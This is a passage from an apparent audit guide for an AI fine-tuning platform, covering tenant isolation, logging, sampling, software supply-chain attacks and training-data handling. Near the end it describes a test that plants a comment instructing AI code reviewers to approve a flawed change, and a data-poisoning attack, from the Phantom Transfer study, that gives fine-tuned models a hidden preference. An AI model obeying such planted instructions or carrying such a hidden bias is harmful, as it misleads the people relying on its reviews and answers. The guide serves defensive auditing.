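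Auditors can use the repairs Fireworks made after its breach as a rough list of settings to check. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company revoked excess permissions, tightened network routes, strengthened its logging, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. These repairs don't establish what caused the breach, since a company repairing its systems will often fix every problem it finds.

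### Customers who share a machine

Graphics processors are expensive, so platforms try to keep them busy and may run several customers' jobs on one machine. Containers separate the jobs, but all the containers share the machine's operating system. A flaw in the underlying software can let one job escape its container and reach everything else on the machine.

In September 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. The flaw could give a malicious container access to the whole machine. NVIDIA partly fixed it in version 1.16.2 and closed the remaining gap in version 1.17.4 the following February. Wiz disclosed another container escape in the toolkit in July 2025, which NVIDIA fixed in version 1.17.8.

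The auditor obtains the toolkit version on every machine with a graphics processor and compares it with NVIDIA's current security notices. Checking every machine is better than sampling because an attacker needs only one outdated machine, and a script can query them all. The auditor should also compare the release date of each fix with the date P installed it. For the 2024 flaw, a company that installed 1.16.2 within a day and closed the ticket would have stayed vulnerable until it installed the second fix.

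Old software seems to be a widespread problem among companies that rent out AI computers. ClawBeat's *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026) summarises preliminary tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that basic unpatched flaws were the main weakness. P's auditor could run a tool released by SemiAnalysis that compares the software on a cluster with lists of known flaws.

Patching fixes only known flaws, so P also needs a boundary that doesn't depend on containers. It could run each customer's job on its own physical machine or in its own virtual machine, which has a separate operating system. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends isolated training environments, and OWASP's *Development-time threats* suggests separating the area where engineers train models from other development areas. Ray's maintainers advise running jobs that need isolation on separate clusters,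 because Ray doesn't try to isolate jobs within a cluster.

If P's procedure requires separate clusters for each customer, the auditor can check whether every job of the year complied. The placement records list each job's machine, start time and end time, so a short script can find any two customers whose jobs overlapped on one cluster. P's engineers may have put customers on the same cluster to save money during a busy week without thinking of it as a security decision.

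Some platforms can't separate customers this way. In a shared-model design like JoyNexus, software keeps customers apart, and the auditor has to test that separation directly. One way is to train two test adapters at the same time, each on data with its own distinctive phrases, and check that neither has learned the other's phrases. A clean result is reassuring but fairly weak evidence that the separation works, because a small leak might not change a model's answers.

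### Logs that the people they record can change

An engineer who misuses a job, or an intruder with an engineer's credentials, has a reason to alter the log afterwards. Under LOG-10, the Cloud Security Alliance expects platform providers to protect audit records with tamper-resistant or immutable storage and to keep them separate from operational data. RAND also recommends backups that nobody can change. In practice, P would send its logs to a separate cloud account whose storage blocks deletions for a fixed period, and nobody who runs training would have administrator rights there.

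The auditor can ask the engineer with the widest ordinary rights to try to delete a log entry from the test job. The attempt should fail and set off an alert. The test job should also be unable to alter its own entries. The auditor also needs to know who can shorten the retention period or close the account, because those people could remove the log without deleting individual entries.

LOG-04 adds a privacy requirement that P's engineers should not have permanent access to logs about particular customers without approval and an operational reason. If all 15 engineers on P's platform team can read every customer's job log at any time, the auditor should record this under LOG-04, even if this access helps the engineers solve problems quickly.

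A protected log may still be incomplete. The attackers in the second ShadowRay campaign held their processor use at about 60 percent, and on at least one cluster Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a hidden program was using them. P should not depend on the training software to measure processor use. The auditor can compare the scheduler's record of processor hours with the cloud company's bill and ask P to explain any difference.

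Logs help a company work out what an intruder took. Hugging Face reconstructed its July intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a slower process from a customer's perspective. Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which proved to be synthetic test data. On 6 November it warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed which data. The confirmation came 33 days after Fireworks found the first intrusion, but because there was a second intrusion, it is unclear how much of the delay came from poor records.

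P's auditor can time a similar search by picking a past job and asking P to list every file the job's credentials opened, every machine it ran on, and everyone who has read its checkpoints. If P needs three days and two engineers for one job, it would struggle to do the same for 40 customers after a real breach.

Alerts need to be tested separately. METR overlooked the misuse of its key partly because its staff were accustomed to heavy use and frequent errors, and because the key had no spending limit. Greig cites incident responders at Google's Mandiant who saw some victims of stolen model access incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. P's monitoring should raise an alert when the second test customer tries to read the first one's files. The auditor runs this test, preferably on a Saturday, and records when the alert arrives and when somebody opens it.

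### From checkpoint to served model

Checkpoints are easy to forget because most have no use once the job finishes, but they may contain nearly everything in the final adapter. The unfinished weights that intruders reached at Fireworks were probably checkpoints. The auditor should look for checkpoints kept past P's deletion date and try to open one with another job's credentials. The auditor should test the signatures on these files separately.

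To test integration, the auditor can trace several adapters in current use from their registry entries back to the jobs that produced them. An adapter with no matching job may have come from an engineer's experiment or from an intruder.

The serving log should also show which existing adapters P attached to each version of Model B in the days after the warning in May. If the registry contains only the name "Model B", P can't tell which version it used, and the next change of version will cause the same confusion.

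In the last test, the auditor uses the second test customer's key to request an answer from the first customer's adapter on the served model. The service should refuse. The researchers who examined Vertex AI found a related weakness at this step: by deploying a malicious model, they could copy other fine-tuned models in the same project. P does not let customers upload adapters, but a platform that does would have to treat each upload as potentially malicious software.

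P also needs a way to reverse a release. The auditor can ask for the record of the last withdrawal and check how long the faulty adapter kept serving requests after P decided to withdraw it. If P has never withdrawn an adapter, it can rehearse a withdrawal with the test customer's adapter.

### Five questions for operations staff

Interviews can uncover habits that don't show up in the system's settings. The auditor should talk to the people who run the jobs, including someone who works nights or weekends, without their managers present. Open questions work better than questions with an obvious right answer, such as "Do you follow the access procedure?", which people will almost always answer with a yes.

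| Question | Record that would confirm the answer |
|---|---|
| How can you start a job without going through the API? | Scheduler's job list, matched to API requests |
| When did you last log in to a training machine as an administrator, and why? | The machine's login record and a ticket from the same day |
| What happens to a job's credentials if the job crashes? | Issue and expiry times for the last five jobs that crashed |
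| What do you do when a security check is holding up the queue? | Change history of the check's settings |
| If one customer's job opened another's file, who would find out, and how soon? | The alert from the auditor's own test, with the time when somebody opened it |

The fourth question might have led an engineer to mention the three weeks in August when P's hash check was turned off. Staff often talk freely about turning off a check if they saw it as a sensible way to clear a backlog. The auditor should ask the question before looking at the change history with them, since people tend to fit their answers to a record in front of them.

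When asked the same question, one engineer may say that only the scheduler can start jobs, while another describes a script for urgent cases. This discrepancy isn't a finding by itself, but it gives the auditor a reason to look for jobs that the script started.

### How many jobs are enough

Some checks need a person's judgement, such as deciding whether an engineer had a good reason to restart a job by hand. The auditor can't do this for 1,200 jobs and has to take a random sample. The arithmetic is short. If a share p of all jobs deviates from the procedure, the chance that one randomly chosen job is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n jobs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − c, where c is the confidence the auditor wants, gives

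n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of jobs deviate, the auditor needs a sample of 59 jobs with no deviations, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4. If 5 percent or more of all jobs deviated, a sample of 59 would contain no deviating jobs less than 5 percent of the time.

| Jobs tested, all clean | Deviation rate is below (95 percent confidence) | That share of P's 1,200 jobs |
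|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3 percent | about 135 |
| 59 | 5 percent | 60 |
| 149 | 2 percent | 24 |
| 299 | 1 percent | 12 |

Auditors often use samples of about 25, but the first row shows that a sample of this size cannot rule out that P mishandled more than 100 jobs. The formula assumes a very large number of jobs, so it slightly overstates the sample sizes needed for P. A sample of 57 would be enough in the second row and 264 in the last.

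The auditor should define what counts as a deviation before drawing the sample, because it is tempting to excuse an awkward case after finding it. If one of the 59 jobs deviates, the auditor can claim only that the deviation rate is below about 8 percent, and still has to find out what went wrong.

The sample also has to match the claim. About 400 of P's jobs in the audit period, October 2025 to September 2026, ran on the old scheduler. A random sample of 59 would include about 20 of them, which would support only a claim of "below 14 percent" for that scheduler. To make the 5 percent claim about each scheduler, the auditor needs a sample of nearly 59 jobs from each.

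One test can be enough for a setting that software applies automatically to every job. For example, the same code checks every API request and refuses those without credentials. But one test is enough only if nobody can override the setting for a single job, the change history covers the whole period and contains no unexplained change, and only a few people can alter the setting or its history. The auditor also has to test a request that should be refused as well as one that should succeed, and repeat the test for each separate system. P moved to a new scheduler, so a test in September can't be used as evidence for the previous autumn. For that period, the auditor needs the old scheduler's saved settings and logs.

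P's hash check would have failed these conditions because of the lapse in August.

Random samples are also a weak defence against deliberate misuse, since an intruder may need only one job. The auditor should test every job wherever a computer can do the comparison, then examine by hand any job that an engineer started manually, ran at odd hours, or restarted with different settings, and any job missing from P's own list.

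## Testing the security of the pipeline's code

The scheduler can run every job as P's procedures require and still produce tampered adapters if someone has altered the code inside the jobs. MDS-01 includes codebase security in the policy review but has no test for it. The auditor can use tests from AIS-12, the matrix's control on source code. For a platform provider, the Cloud Security Alliance lists version control, mandatory peer review, static analysis (an automated search for flaws that doesn't run the code), required checks before a change reaches production, and a sample of approval records.

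### Code that P wrote and code that P only runs

The AIS-12 checks cover a platform's orchestration code, deployment settings, automation scripts and infrastructure definitions (the files that software uses to set up servers and networks). They don't cover training scripts, which the Alliance mentions only in its advice to model providers, perhaps because it didn't expect a platform to write any. P wrote one, so the auditor should add that script to the checks, along with the container images in which it runs.

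On a platform that, unlike P, accepts customers' scripts, each customer is responsible for what its script does. The platform is responsible for isolating the script, for any image it supplies, and for recording which version ran.

Most of the code in a training image comes from third parties. Suppose P's main image contains 212 software packages, and P's engineers wrote four of them. Nobody could reasonably expect P to read the other 208 line by line, but P chose them and its customers can't see them. P therefore owes its customers an accurate list of packages, a trusted source for each one, prompt fixes, and a way to find every image that contains a bad release.

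The Alliance has checks for this too. Under AIS-04, the auditor assesses how the platform merges and scans its suppliers' component lists, known as software bills of materials. Under AIS-06, the auditor looks at how the platform revalidates components from model providers and application providers. Some model makers publish Python code that a job has to run in order to load their model, and P should review that code as carefully as its own. (Malicious code hidden in the weight files needs different tests.)

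The nine measures that the Cloud Security Alliance recommends to model providers under MDS-01 all suit P to some extent:

| Measure for model providers | How it carries over to P |
|---|---|
| List of trusted code sources | Fully. The list should include package indexes and sources of container images. |
| Code review and automated security testing | Fully for code that P wrote. Tests that attack a running program suit the API better than a training script. |
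| Restricted repository access, with multi-factor login | Fully |
| Dependency updates and scanning | Fully, and for P's build tools as well |
| Training in secure coding | Fully, though an attendance list is weak evidence of skill |
| Separate controls for each pipeline stage | Partly. The cloud company supplies some of the separation. |
| Regular audits and updates | Fully |
| Incident response plan | Fully. The plan should include a malicious package. |
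| Written procedures, with thresholds for accepting flaws | Fully. P should decide in advance how serious a flaw has to be to block a release. |

P may also need this evidence for its customers. HITRUST requires certified companies to version and track their training code and pipeline settings, but a company can rely entirely on its AI platform to meet this requirement. If the software company wanted HITRUST certification, it would probably ask P for the records.

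### How malicious packages reached machine-learning code

In December 2022, an attacker exploited the way Python's installer chooses between package sources. The daily test releases of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own index. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The installer chose the PyPI copy, which stole files, including login keys, from Linux users.

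Two years later, attackers broke into the automated build of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to two releases. They then used a stolen token that the project hadn't revoked to publish two more. PyPI published an analysis of the attack the following week.

The 2026 cases are more worrying for P because one theft led to the next. Akamai traces them to Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. Attackers stole an access token through a badly configured workflow in Trivy's repository and used it three weeks later, on 19 March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes malicious releases of two more packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, to a token exposed through Trivy. The developers of LiteLLM, which gives programs a common interface to many language models, had been running Trivy as a security check. P's scanners also run inside its build system,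 often with access to its secrets, so they need the same restrictions as any other outside code.

| Case | Exposure | How it came to light | Control that would have protected P |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test releases | 25 to 30 December 2022 | PyTorch's developers learned of the duplicate name on 30 December | A fixed source and hash for each package |
| Ultralytics | 4 to 7 December 2024, in two rounds | Users noticed the miner | A waiting period for new releases |
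| Two packages imitating DeepSeek's name | About an hour on 29 January 2025 | The security company Positive Technologies found them | A list of approved packages |
| tj-actions, a component of automated builds | 14 to 15 March 2025 | The security company StepSecurity saw unexpected network traffic | Pinning build components to an exact commit |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March 2026, for 40 minutes to three hours | The malware crashed a researcher's machine | Exact versions for all packages, including indirect ones |
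| Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | A few hours on 30 April 2026 | Outsiders flagged the releases on PyPI | Exact versions, or a waiting period |
| TanStack, 42 packages | 11 May 2026, for up to an hour before the first warnings | An outside researcher noticed within 26 minutes | Exact versions, or a waiting period |

Sources disagree about how long the LiteLLM releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. But according to Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48 and PyPI blocked the project at 13:38. LiteLLM also warns that anyone who installed the package before 16:00 may be affected. The auditor should search P's build logs for the longest of these periods, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

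LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its developers had pinned the version of every dependency. Companies that never chose to install LiteLLM could still get the malware if another package they used required LiteLLM without specifying a version.

Attackers also interfered with the warnings. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public discussion as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. In the Lightning case, a project account closed a researcher's report within about a minute. P therefore needs a source of warnings besides the affected project's own page.

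The attacks continued into the summer. StepSecurity describes malicious code in version 0.8.101 of ensmallen, a package for machine learning on graphs, and in related biology packages. As with Lightning, the code ran as soon as a program imported the package. A training job using ensmallen on 8 June 2026 could have exposed its credentials before it read any data.

A rule against installing any release less than seven days old would have kept out all the malicious packages in the table. It would not have stopped the tj-actions attack, in which the attackers redirected existing version labels to new code. The delay also postpones security fixes, so P would need an exception for urgent ones, approved by a second person. The delay works only because other people install new releases straight away and discover the malware.

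### Testing the safeguards around P's repositories

The auditor first exports the list of accounts that can change P's code and compares it with the current staff list. P should enforce multi-factor login for everyone, so that no engineer can switch it off. Access tokens for programs usually work without a second factor, so the auditor also needs a list of those tokens, with their age, permissions and last use. Attackers got into TanStack, which makes JavaScript libraries for web applications, through an automated workflow, although Endor Labs reports that all of TanStack's maintainers used two-factor login. The auditor should therefore also check what P's workflows can do when an outsider proposes a change.

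To test peer review, the auditor tries to add a harmless change directly to the protected version of the training code from an ordinary engineer's account. The repository should block it. A short script can then list every change made during the year that had no approval or that its author altered after approval. The auditor should also find out who can suspend the review requirement. Administrators often can, and P may have a good reason to allow this in an emergency, but each suspension needs a record and a later review.

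The Alliance suggests checking infrastructure definitions with static-analysis tools such as kube-linter and tfsec. The auditor can add a container with administrator rights to a test branch and see whether the tool blocks the change or only prints a warning. Static analysis can't determine what an engineer intended, though. A line that drops every tenth training record is valid Python, and only someone who knows what the script should do is likely to object to it.

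Dependency tests start with the lock file, which lists the exact version and ideally the hash of every package, including packages that other packages require. The auditor asks P to rebuild an image from this file on a machine that can reach only the approved sources. If the build fails, something came from elsewhere. If it succeeds, the new image's package list should match the production image's.

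Scanners compare such a list with databases of known flaws and known malicious releases, so they can't recognise an attack that nobody has reported. The databases can also be wrong. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) contains Lightning AI's warning about versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. But it lists the package as "pytorch-lightning", although an outside analysis found that the attacker had published only "lightning", and its machine-readable field lists only 2.6.3. A scanner that relied on this record alone could miss both malicious releases, so P should also search for the "lightning" package by name.

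Secret scanning has to include the repository's full history, because a password deleted last year is still in the older versions. The auditor can try to add a fake key to a test branch and check that the repository rejects it. For real keys that P's scanner found during the year, the auditor should look for evidence that P revoked them, because anyone who copied a key can still use it after P deletes it from the file.

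Finally, the auditor submits an unsigned container image to the test cluster, which should reject it. The cluster should also reject an image that has a valid signature but was built from an unapproved branch. Otherwise any engineer who can start a build can get unreviewed code signed and run it there.

### Tracing one job back to its code

Each of these safeguards can pass its own test even if the records between them don't connect. To check that they do, the auditor picks a finished job and traces its records backwards. Suppose the auditor picks one of the software company's jobs from 14 July 2026.

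| Link | What the auditor finds | What a break would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Job to container image | The scheduler recorded the image's digest, a hash of its exact contents | If P recorded only a label such as "trainer:latest", someone could have moved the label, and nobody could tell which code ran |
| Image to build record | P's build service made an image with this digest on 9 July | Someone built the image on another machine, outside P's checks |
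| Build record to commit | The build used a particular commit, a saved version of the code, from the protected branch | The image may contain code that never went through review |
| Commit to reviewer | One engineer wrote the change, and another approved the final version before the build | One person could change every customer's training |
| Build record to dependency list | The list has 212 packages, with hashes | P can't establish whether the image contained a bad release |

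So far the trace is complete. But when the auditor starts the same image in the test environment, they find 214 packages, including two that a start-up script downloads each time a job begins, without fixed versions. The digest therefore doesn't determine which code ran, and the two packages could have been different on each of the year's jobs. This would be a serious finding, even though P's records passed at every link. An engineer probably added the script to avoid rebuilding the image.

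P's 1,200 jobs may have used only 38 different images. In that case, the auditor can use a script to match every job to its image and trace all 38 images instead of a sample of jobs.

Costa did a similar trace from the outside in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*. Lightning is the main package of the PyTorch Lightning training framework and has over 11 million downloads a month. The two malicious releases had no matching GitHub release or automated build, and were made with Python 3.14.3 instead of 3.9.25. The project normally publishes three packages within seconds of each other, but this time only one appeared.

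Costa concludes that the attacker used valid publishing credentials outside the normal route, but that the records can't establish how the attacker got those credentials. P's auditor should expect the same limit. The auditor can tell from a missing build record that an image came from somewhere else, but will need login records and interviews to find out who made it.

LiteLLM's developers later used this method to clear its older releases. They downloaded 20 packages from PyPI and compared the contents of each with the corresponding commit. P can do the same after an incident only if it keeps both the images and the history of its code.

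### What build provenance can prove

The records in this trace are more useful if nobody can forge them. Build provenance is a record of who or what built a piece of software, by which process and from which inputs. An attestation is a signed statement containing such a record. The usual yardstick is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

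| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the software was built | Against mistakes. Anyone could forge the record. |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing each other and keeps signing keys away from the build's own steps | Against tampering during the build |

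P could reach level 1 quickly because its build service already keeps records. Level 2 would make it hard to replace a finished image unnoticed, but only if somebody verifies the signature, so the unsigned-image test matters. For level 3, the auditor can have one test build leave a file in the shared cache and check whether the next build uses it. Another test build can try to read the signing key.

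The TanStack attack shows that a valid attestation doesn't prove code is safe. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, the attacker combined three weaknesses. A workflow ran code from a stranger's proposed change. That code left malicious files in a cache that the project's trusted release build later used. During that build, the malicious code took a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory. TanStack's *Postmortem* states that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes and stole no long-lived tokens for npm, the JavaScript package index.

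Kurmi (2026) reported that the malicious packages had valid level 3 attestations. The attestations correctly identified the project's own release process as the source, but the attacker's code was running inside that process. It's debatable whether the build deserved level 3, because that level requires the service to stop one run from influencing another, and a poisoned cache is such an influence. Either way, a customer who checked only the signature would have accepted the packages.

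The TanStack attack also weakens one of Costa's arguments about Lightning. A related package, torchmetrics, uses trusted publishing, in which each release gets a temporary credential and the project stores no permanent token. Costa calls this a structural guarantee, but TanStack used trusted publishing too, and attackers got around it eleven days after the Lightning attack. Trusted publishing is still worth adopting because it removes the kind of permanent token that attackers used against Ultralytics. Akamai reports that Telnyx adopted it after its own incident. But P needs to protect the workflow that requests the credential as carefully as a password.

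A valid build attestation also doesn't prove that the source code was harmless, that its dependencies were safe, or that the reviewer read the change. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification added a separate Source Track to cover how code changes, but it leaves the expected process to the repository's owner. An attestation that P followed its own review process is therefore only as good as that process, so the auditor has to read its rules.

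### When an AI system wrote the change

P's engineers may use AI coding agents to write much of the pipeline's code. The Alliance requires peer review under AIS-12 but doesn't define "peer", and P's existing rules may no longer work as intended.

Repositories can stop people from approving their own changes. But if an agent has its own account, the repository treats the agent as the author. An engineer can then tell the agent what to write and approve the result, so the change appears to have a separate author and reviewer when only one person was involved. The auditor should match each agent's changes to the person who gave the instruction and count those that the same person approved. If P doesn't record who instructed the agent, it can't demonstrate that anyone independent reviewed the code.

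Independent reviewers may also be approving more code than they can read. Suppose agents wrote 1,050 of the 1,500 changes that P merged into its pipeline code during the year, and that one afternoon an engineer approved 26 changes in 70 minutes. Those 26 changes altered 9,400 lines, so the engineer approved about 134 lines a minute. Some of those lines may have been automatic formatting, but nobody reviews training code properly at that speed. The auditor can calculate this rate for every reviewer, then ask the fastest reviewers to explain a change they approved.

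There is evidence that code written by language models needs careful reading. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks and found known types of security flaw in 45 percent of the results. Those models are now old, so the rate for current ones may be quite different.

Attackers have also started to imitate coding agents. Costa lists commits under the name "Claude Code", Anthropic's coding agent, among the signs of the 2026 package attacks. Git, which most repositories use, lets people enter any author name, and a busy reviewer could easily mistake such a commit for routine work. The auditor should check which account uploaded each commit attributed to an agent and whether the commit has a valid signature.

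P might also use an AI reviewer, which may find flaws that a tired engineer would miss. It is still safer to count its work as automated analysis under AIS-12 and to require approval from a person who neither wrote nor requested the change. The AI reviewer may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code, and an attacker can put instructions to it in the code. The auditor can test whether such instructions work by submitting a change with an obvious flaw and a comment telling AI reviewers to approve it. The auditor should do this with management's permission and in a copy of the repository, so that the flaw can't reach a customer's job.

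## Testing how training and fine-tuning data are used and protected

Carefully reviewed code will still produce a harmful adapter if the training examples have been tampered with. The fourth numbered MDS-01 check in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* covers datasets and pre-trained models but gives no detail about datasets. The matrix's data controls, numbered DSP, supply most of the tests an auditor needs.

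Some of these controls need adapting. DSP-20 covers provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. The platform provider's checks for this control mention prompts, tool outputs and workflow records but not training files, so the auditor should add training files. DSP-23, on data integrity, explicitly covers fine-tuning data and requires dataset versions.

### Supplied, uploaded and derived data

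P holds three kinds of training data. Customers upload their own examples, and P supplies others. Suppose P adds the same 2,000 general examples to every job so that fine-tuning doesn't weaken the model's safety training. P's software derives the third kind from the first two, including converted files, caches, test sets, error reports and logs.

| Test | Data P supplies | Data customers upload | Data P's software derives |
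|---|---|---|---|
| Source and permission | Origin, licence and approval of each version | Customer's confirmation that it may train on the data | Inventory entry that links each copy to its original |
| Access | A second person approves every change | Each time P's staff open a file, a ticket explains why | Same limits as for the original |
| Encryption | Less important if the data is public | Covers transfers, storage and backups | Cached copies become unreadable when P disables the customer's key |
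| Separation between tenants | Shared by design | One test customer can't open the other's file | Two customers who upload identical files don't share a cached copy |
| Retention and deletion | P keeps old versions as evidence | P deletes the file on the agreed date | P deletes every copy with the original |
| Reuse for P's own training | Within the licence | Only with the customer's permission | Same rule, including for logs |

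The 2,000 general examples deserve the closest look because they reach all 40 customers. They belong to P, so the auditor can read them all. FINOS requires explicit approval of the source of any training data, and its *Data Provenance and Source Vetting* adds that the data must be authorised for its intended purpose. A public dataset from an approved source would still fail this second requirement if its licence allowed only research use.

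The customer must establish its right to use the data it uploads. P's auditor checks that P asked the customer to confirm this right and recorded the answer. The software company's claims came from insurers, who may have shared them only to have replies drafted.

An inventory of all this data should help the auditor find the derived copies. HITRUST requires the inventory to record each dataset's provenance and sensitivity, with a review at least every six months. Under DSP-03, the Alliance requires only an annual review, but it expects the inventory to include temporary storage. The auditor can compare P's inventory with the cloud account's list of storage locations. Any location missing from P's inventory may hold copies that P never deletes.

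Error reports are a likely place to find forgotten copies of the data. When preprocessing rejects a broken record, the software may copy the whole record into an error message, and a claimant's medical details could then end up in a log that every engineer can read.

Deletion is hard to prove. DSP-02 requires disposal that leaves data unrecoverable "by any forensic means", but P rents its storage and can't overwrite or destroy the disks. P would instead delete the encryption key and rely on the cloud company's evidence that the disks were wiped or destroyed. The adapter may also have memorised some of the examples, so deleting the training file might not remove everything the customer uploaded. If the contract promises deletion of "all customer data", it should specify whether this includes the adapter.

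To test whether P reuses customers' data, the auditor can hash every file that P's own research jobs read and compare the hashes with those of customers' files. This would find exact copies but miss edited ones. The auditor should also read the contract for phrases such as "to improve our services", which might permit P to train on customers' data even though its sales staff say this never happens.

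Engineers may also copy customers' data to investigate a fault. OWASP says that AI development environments typically contain real, sensitive data, whereas ordinary software developers can usually test with invented data. Under DSP-15, P needs the data owner's permission before it uses production data in a test environment. A customer's support ticket asking for help may not count as permission.

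### Testing controls over data the auditor may not read

P's contracts will probably bar the auditor from opening customers' files. The Alliance's LOG-08 covers a similar problem with logs. If company policy forbids the auditor to read customers' logs, the auditor either cites the policy and skips the step or reviews a test environment instead. Reviewing a test environment is better, but if the auditor has to skip the step, the record should show "not tested".

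The auditor can do much of this testing with the two test customers. As in the test with the recognisable password, the auditor plants an invented phrase, such as "the violet lighthouse at Marrow Bay", in an uploaded file and in one deliberately broken record. After a training job, the auditor searches P's logs, caches and research storage for the phrase. The auditor then deletes the dataset, waits until the deletion deadline has passed, and searches again, this time including the backups. To test encryption, the auditor disables the test customer's key and tries to start another job from the same data. If the job runs, it probably used a copy that the key doesn't protect.

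This evidence is useful only if P treats real customers the same way as the test customer. Without opening any training files, a script can compare the permissions, encryption and deletion settings of the test customer's folder with those of the 40 real customers' folders and report any differences.

The auditor can also write searches that return only numbers. For example, P's engineer could, while the auditor watches, run a script that counts files past their deletion date. Access logs show who opened which file and when, and usually contain nothing from the file. If a check requires reading the examples, P can ask a willing customer to do it.

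P shouldn't give outsiders hashes of short individual records, such as eight-digit policy numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The hash of a 20,000-record file, by contrast, reveals practically nothing about its contents.

OWASP also recommends confidential computing where it is available. This uses hardware features to hide data from engineers even while a program is processing it, which would reduce the number of people the auditor has to worry about. Ordinary encryption does not protect data from an engineer whose account can decrypt it.

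### Checking what preprocessing does to a file

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists maliciously modified data as a risk of collecting and processing data. At P, anyone who can change the preprocessing rules can change every customer's examples without touching the files that customers uploaded.

The auditor starts with a test file that has known faults. It might have 1,000 records, of which 40 are broken, 25 are duplicates and 10 are too long. P's engineers use their written procedure to predict what the software will do with each group, and the auditor compares the prediction with the result. The long records matter most because, if the software silently cuts them to fit, it may remove the last sentence of every long reply. In an insurance letter, that sentence could explain how to appeal.

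For real jobs, the auditor can check the arithmetic without reading anything:

| Software company's job of 14 July 2026 | Records |
|---|---|
| Uploaded | 20,000 |
| Rejected as broken | 140 |
| Set aside for testing | 1,986 |
| Left for training | 17,874 |
| General examples added by P | 2,000 |
| Total used for training | 19,874 |

The second, third and fourth numbers add up to the first, so no uploaded record is missing. A total of 19,901 would have meant that 27 records were added after the upload.

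The preprocessing machine needs protection from the files too, since the intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. With P's permission, the auditor can upload a harmless file that, when the software opens it, tries to run a command and contact a server the auditor controls. The software should reject the file, and if it doesn't, the network should still block the connection.

### Following a dataset from approval to the finished adapter

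RAND recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures to protect training datasets. A hash can reveal changes only after someone has computed it, so its value depends on when that happens. A complete chain has five steps:

1. The customer approves a file, computes its hash and sends the hash to P separately from the upload.
2. P computes the hash of the file it received and compares the two.
3. When preprocessing finishes, P records the hash of the output and the version of the preprocessing code.
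4. The training job computes the hash of the data it is about to use and stops if it differs.
5. P records the hash of the finished adapter alongside all the others.

P's check starts only at step 3, so if an intruder altered the software company's file between upload and preprocessing, P would record the hash of the altered data and find a match at step 4. P can easily close this gap by displaying the file's hash on the upload page and asking the customer to confirm it.

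Step 4 has a smaller gap. If the job computes the hash and then reads the file again from shared storage, somebody could replace the file between the two reads. The job should make its own copy first, then check and use that copy.

To test step 3, the auditor can have P preprocess the test customer's original file again and check whether the hash matches. This works only if P kept the old version of the code and any random numbers it used, such as the seed that decides which records to set aside. If the hashes differ, the cause may be harmless, but P can't show how it got from the upload to the training data.

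HITRUST has a ready-made criterion for connecting these records. A company that creates machine-learning models must explicitly document which dataset version and which pipeline configuration produced each model. HITRUST suggests testing this on a sample of the model versions released in the past year, and measuring the percentage of models with a documented link. For P, an adequate entry would look like this:

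| Part of the link | Entry for the job of 14 July |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Hashes of the uploaded and prepared files, and the version of P's general examples |
| Pipeline configuration | Preprocessing version, container image digest, customer's settings and random seed |
| Starting point | Hash of P's stored copy of Model A |
| Result | Hash of the adapter and its entry in the model registry |

P's software can check all 1,200 jobs for a complete entry. If the engineer who switched off the hash check in August also stopped the software from recording hashes, about 69 jobs would have no dataset hash, and P would have a documented link for about 94 percent of its adapters. P could compute the missing hashes from the stored files now, but they would show only what the files contain today, so P should label those entries as reconstructed.

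Retention rules can conflict with this record. If P deletes datasets after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in September can't recompute the hash of a dataset from March. P should still delete the data on time, but keep the hash, the record counts and the deletion entry. Together these are enough to identify the file if the customer still has a copy.

### A matching hash on a poisoned dataset

Suppose the software company hired a contractor to shorten its 20,000 replies, and the contractor used a language model for the job. An employee of the contractor secretly instructed the model to admire a well-known carmaker, then deleted every reply that mentioned the carmaker or its cars.

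| Date | Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | The contractor delivers the shortened replies | The software company reads 200 and finds them polite and accurate |
| 8 July | The software company approves the file and computes its hash | None yet |
| 13 July | P receives the file | The hash matches |
| 14 July | P prepares the data and starts the job | The hash of the prepared data matches |
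| 15 July | P releases the adapter | The record is complete |

When a claimant asks what to buy to replace a wrecked car, the assistant keeps recommending the same make. Every hash was correct because the contractor's employee had finished altering the training data before anyone computed the first hash.

The example is based on an attack on general question-and-answer data in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told one model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target and trained other models on the rest. Those models often named the target as their favourite, while models trained on clean data almost never did. The rate varied widely. With Reagan as the target, it was 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B but only 6 percent for Gemma-4-12B. Nobody has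 shown that the attack works with carmakers and insurance letters, but it worked with many different targets in the study.

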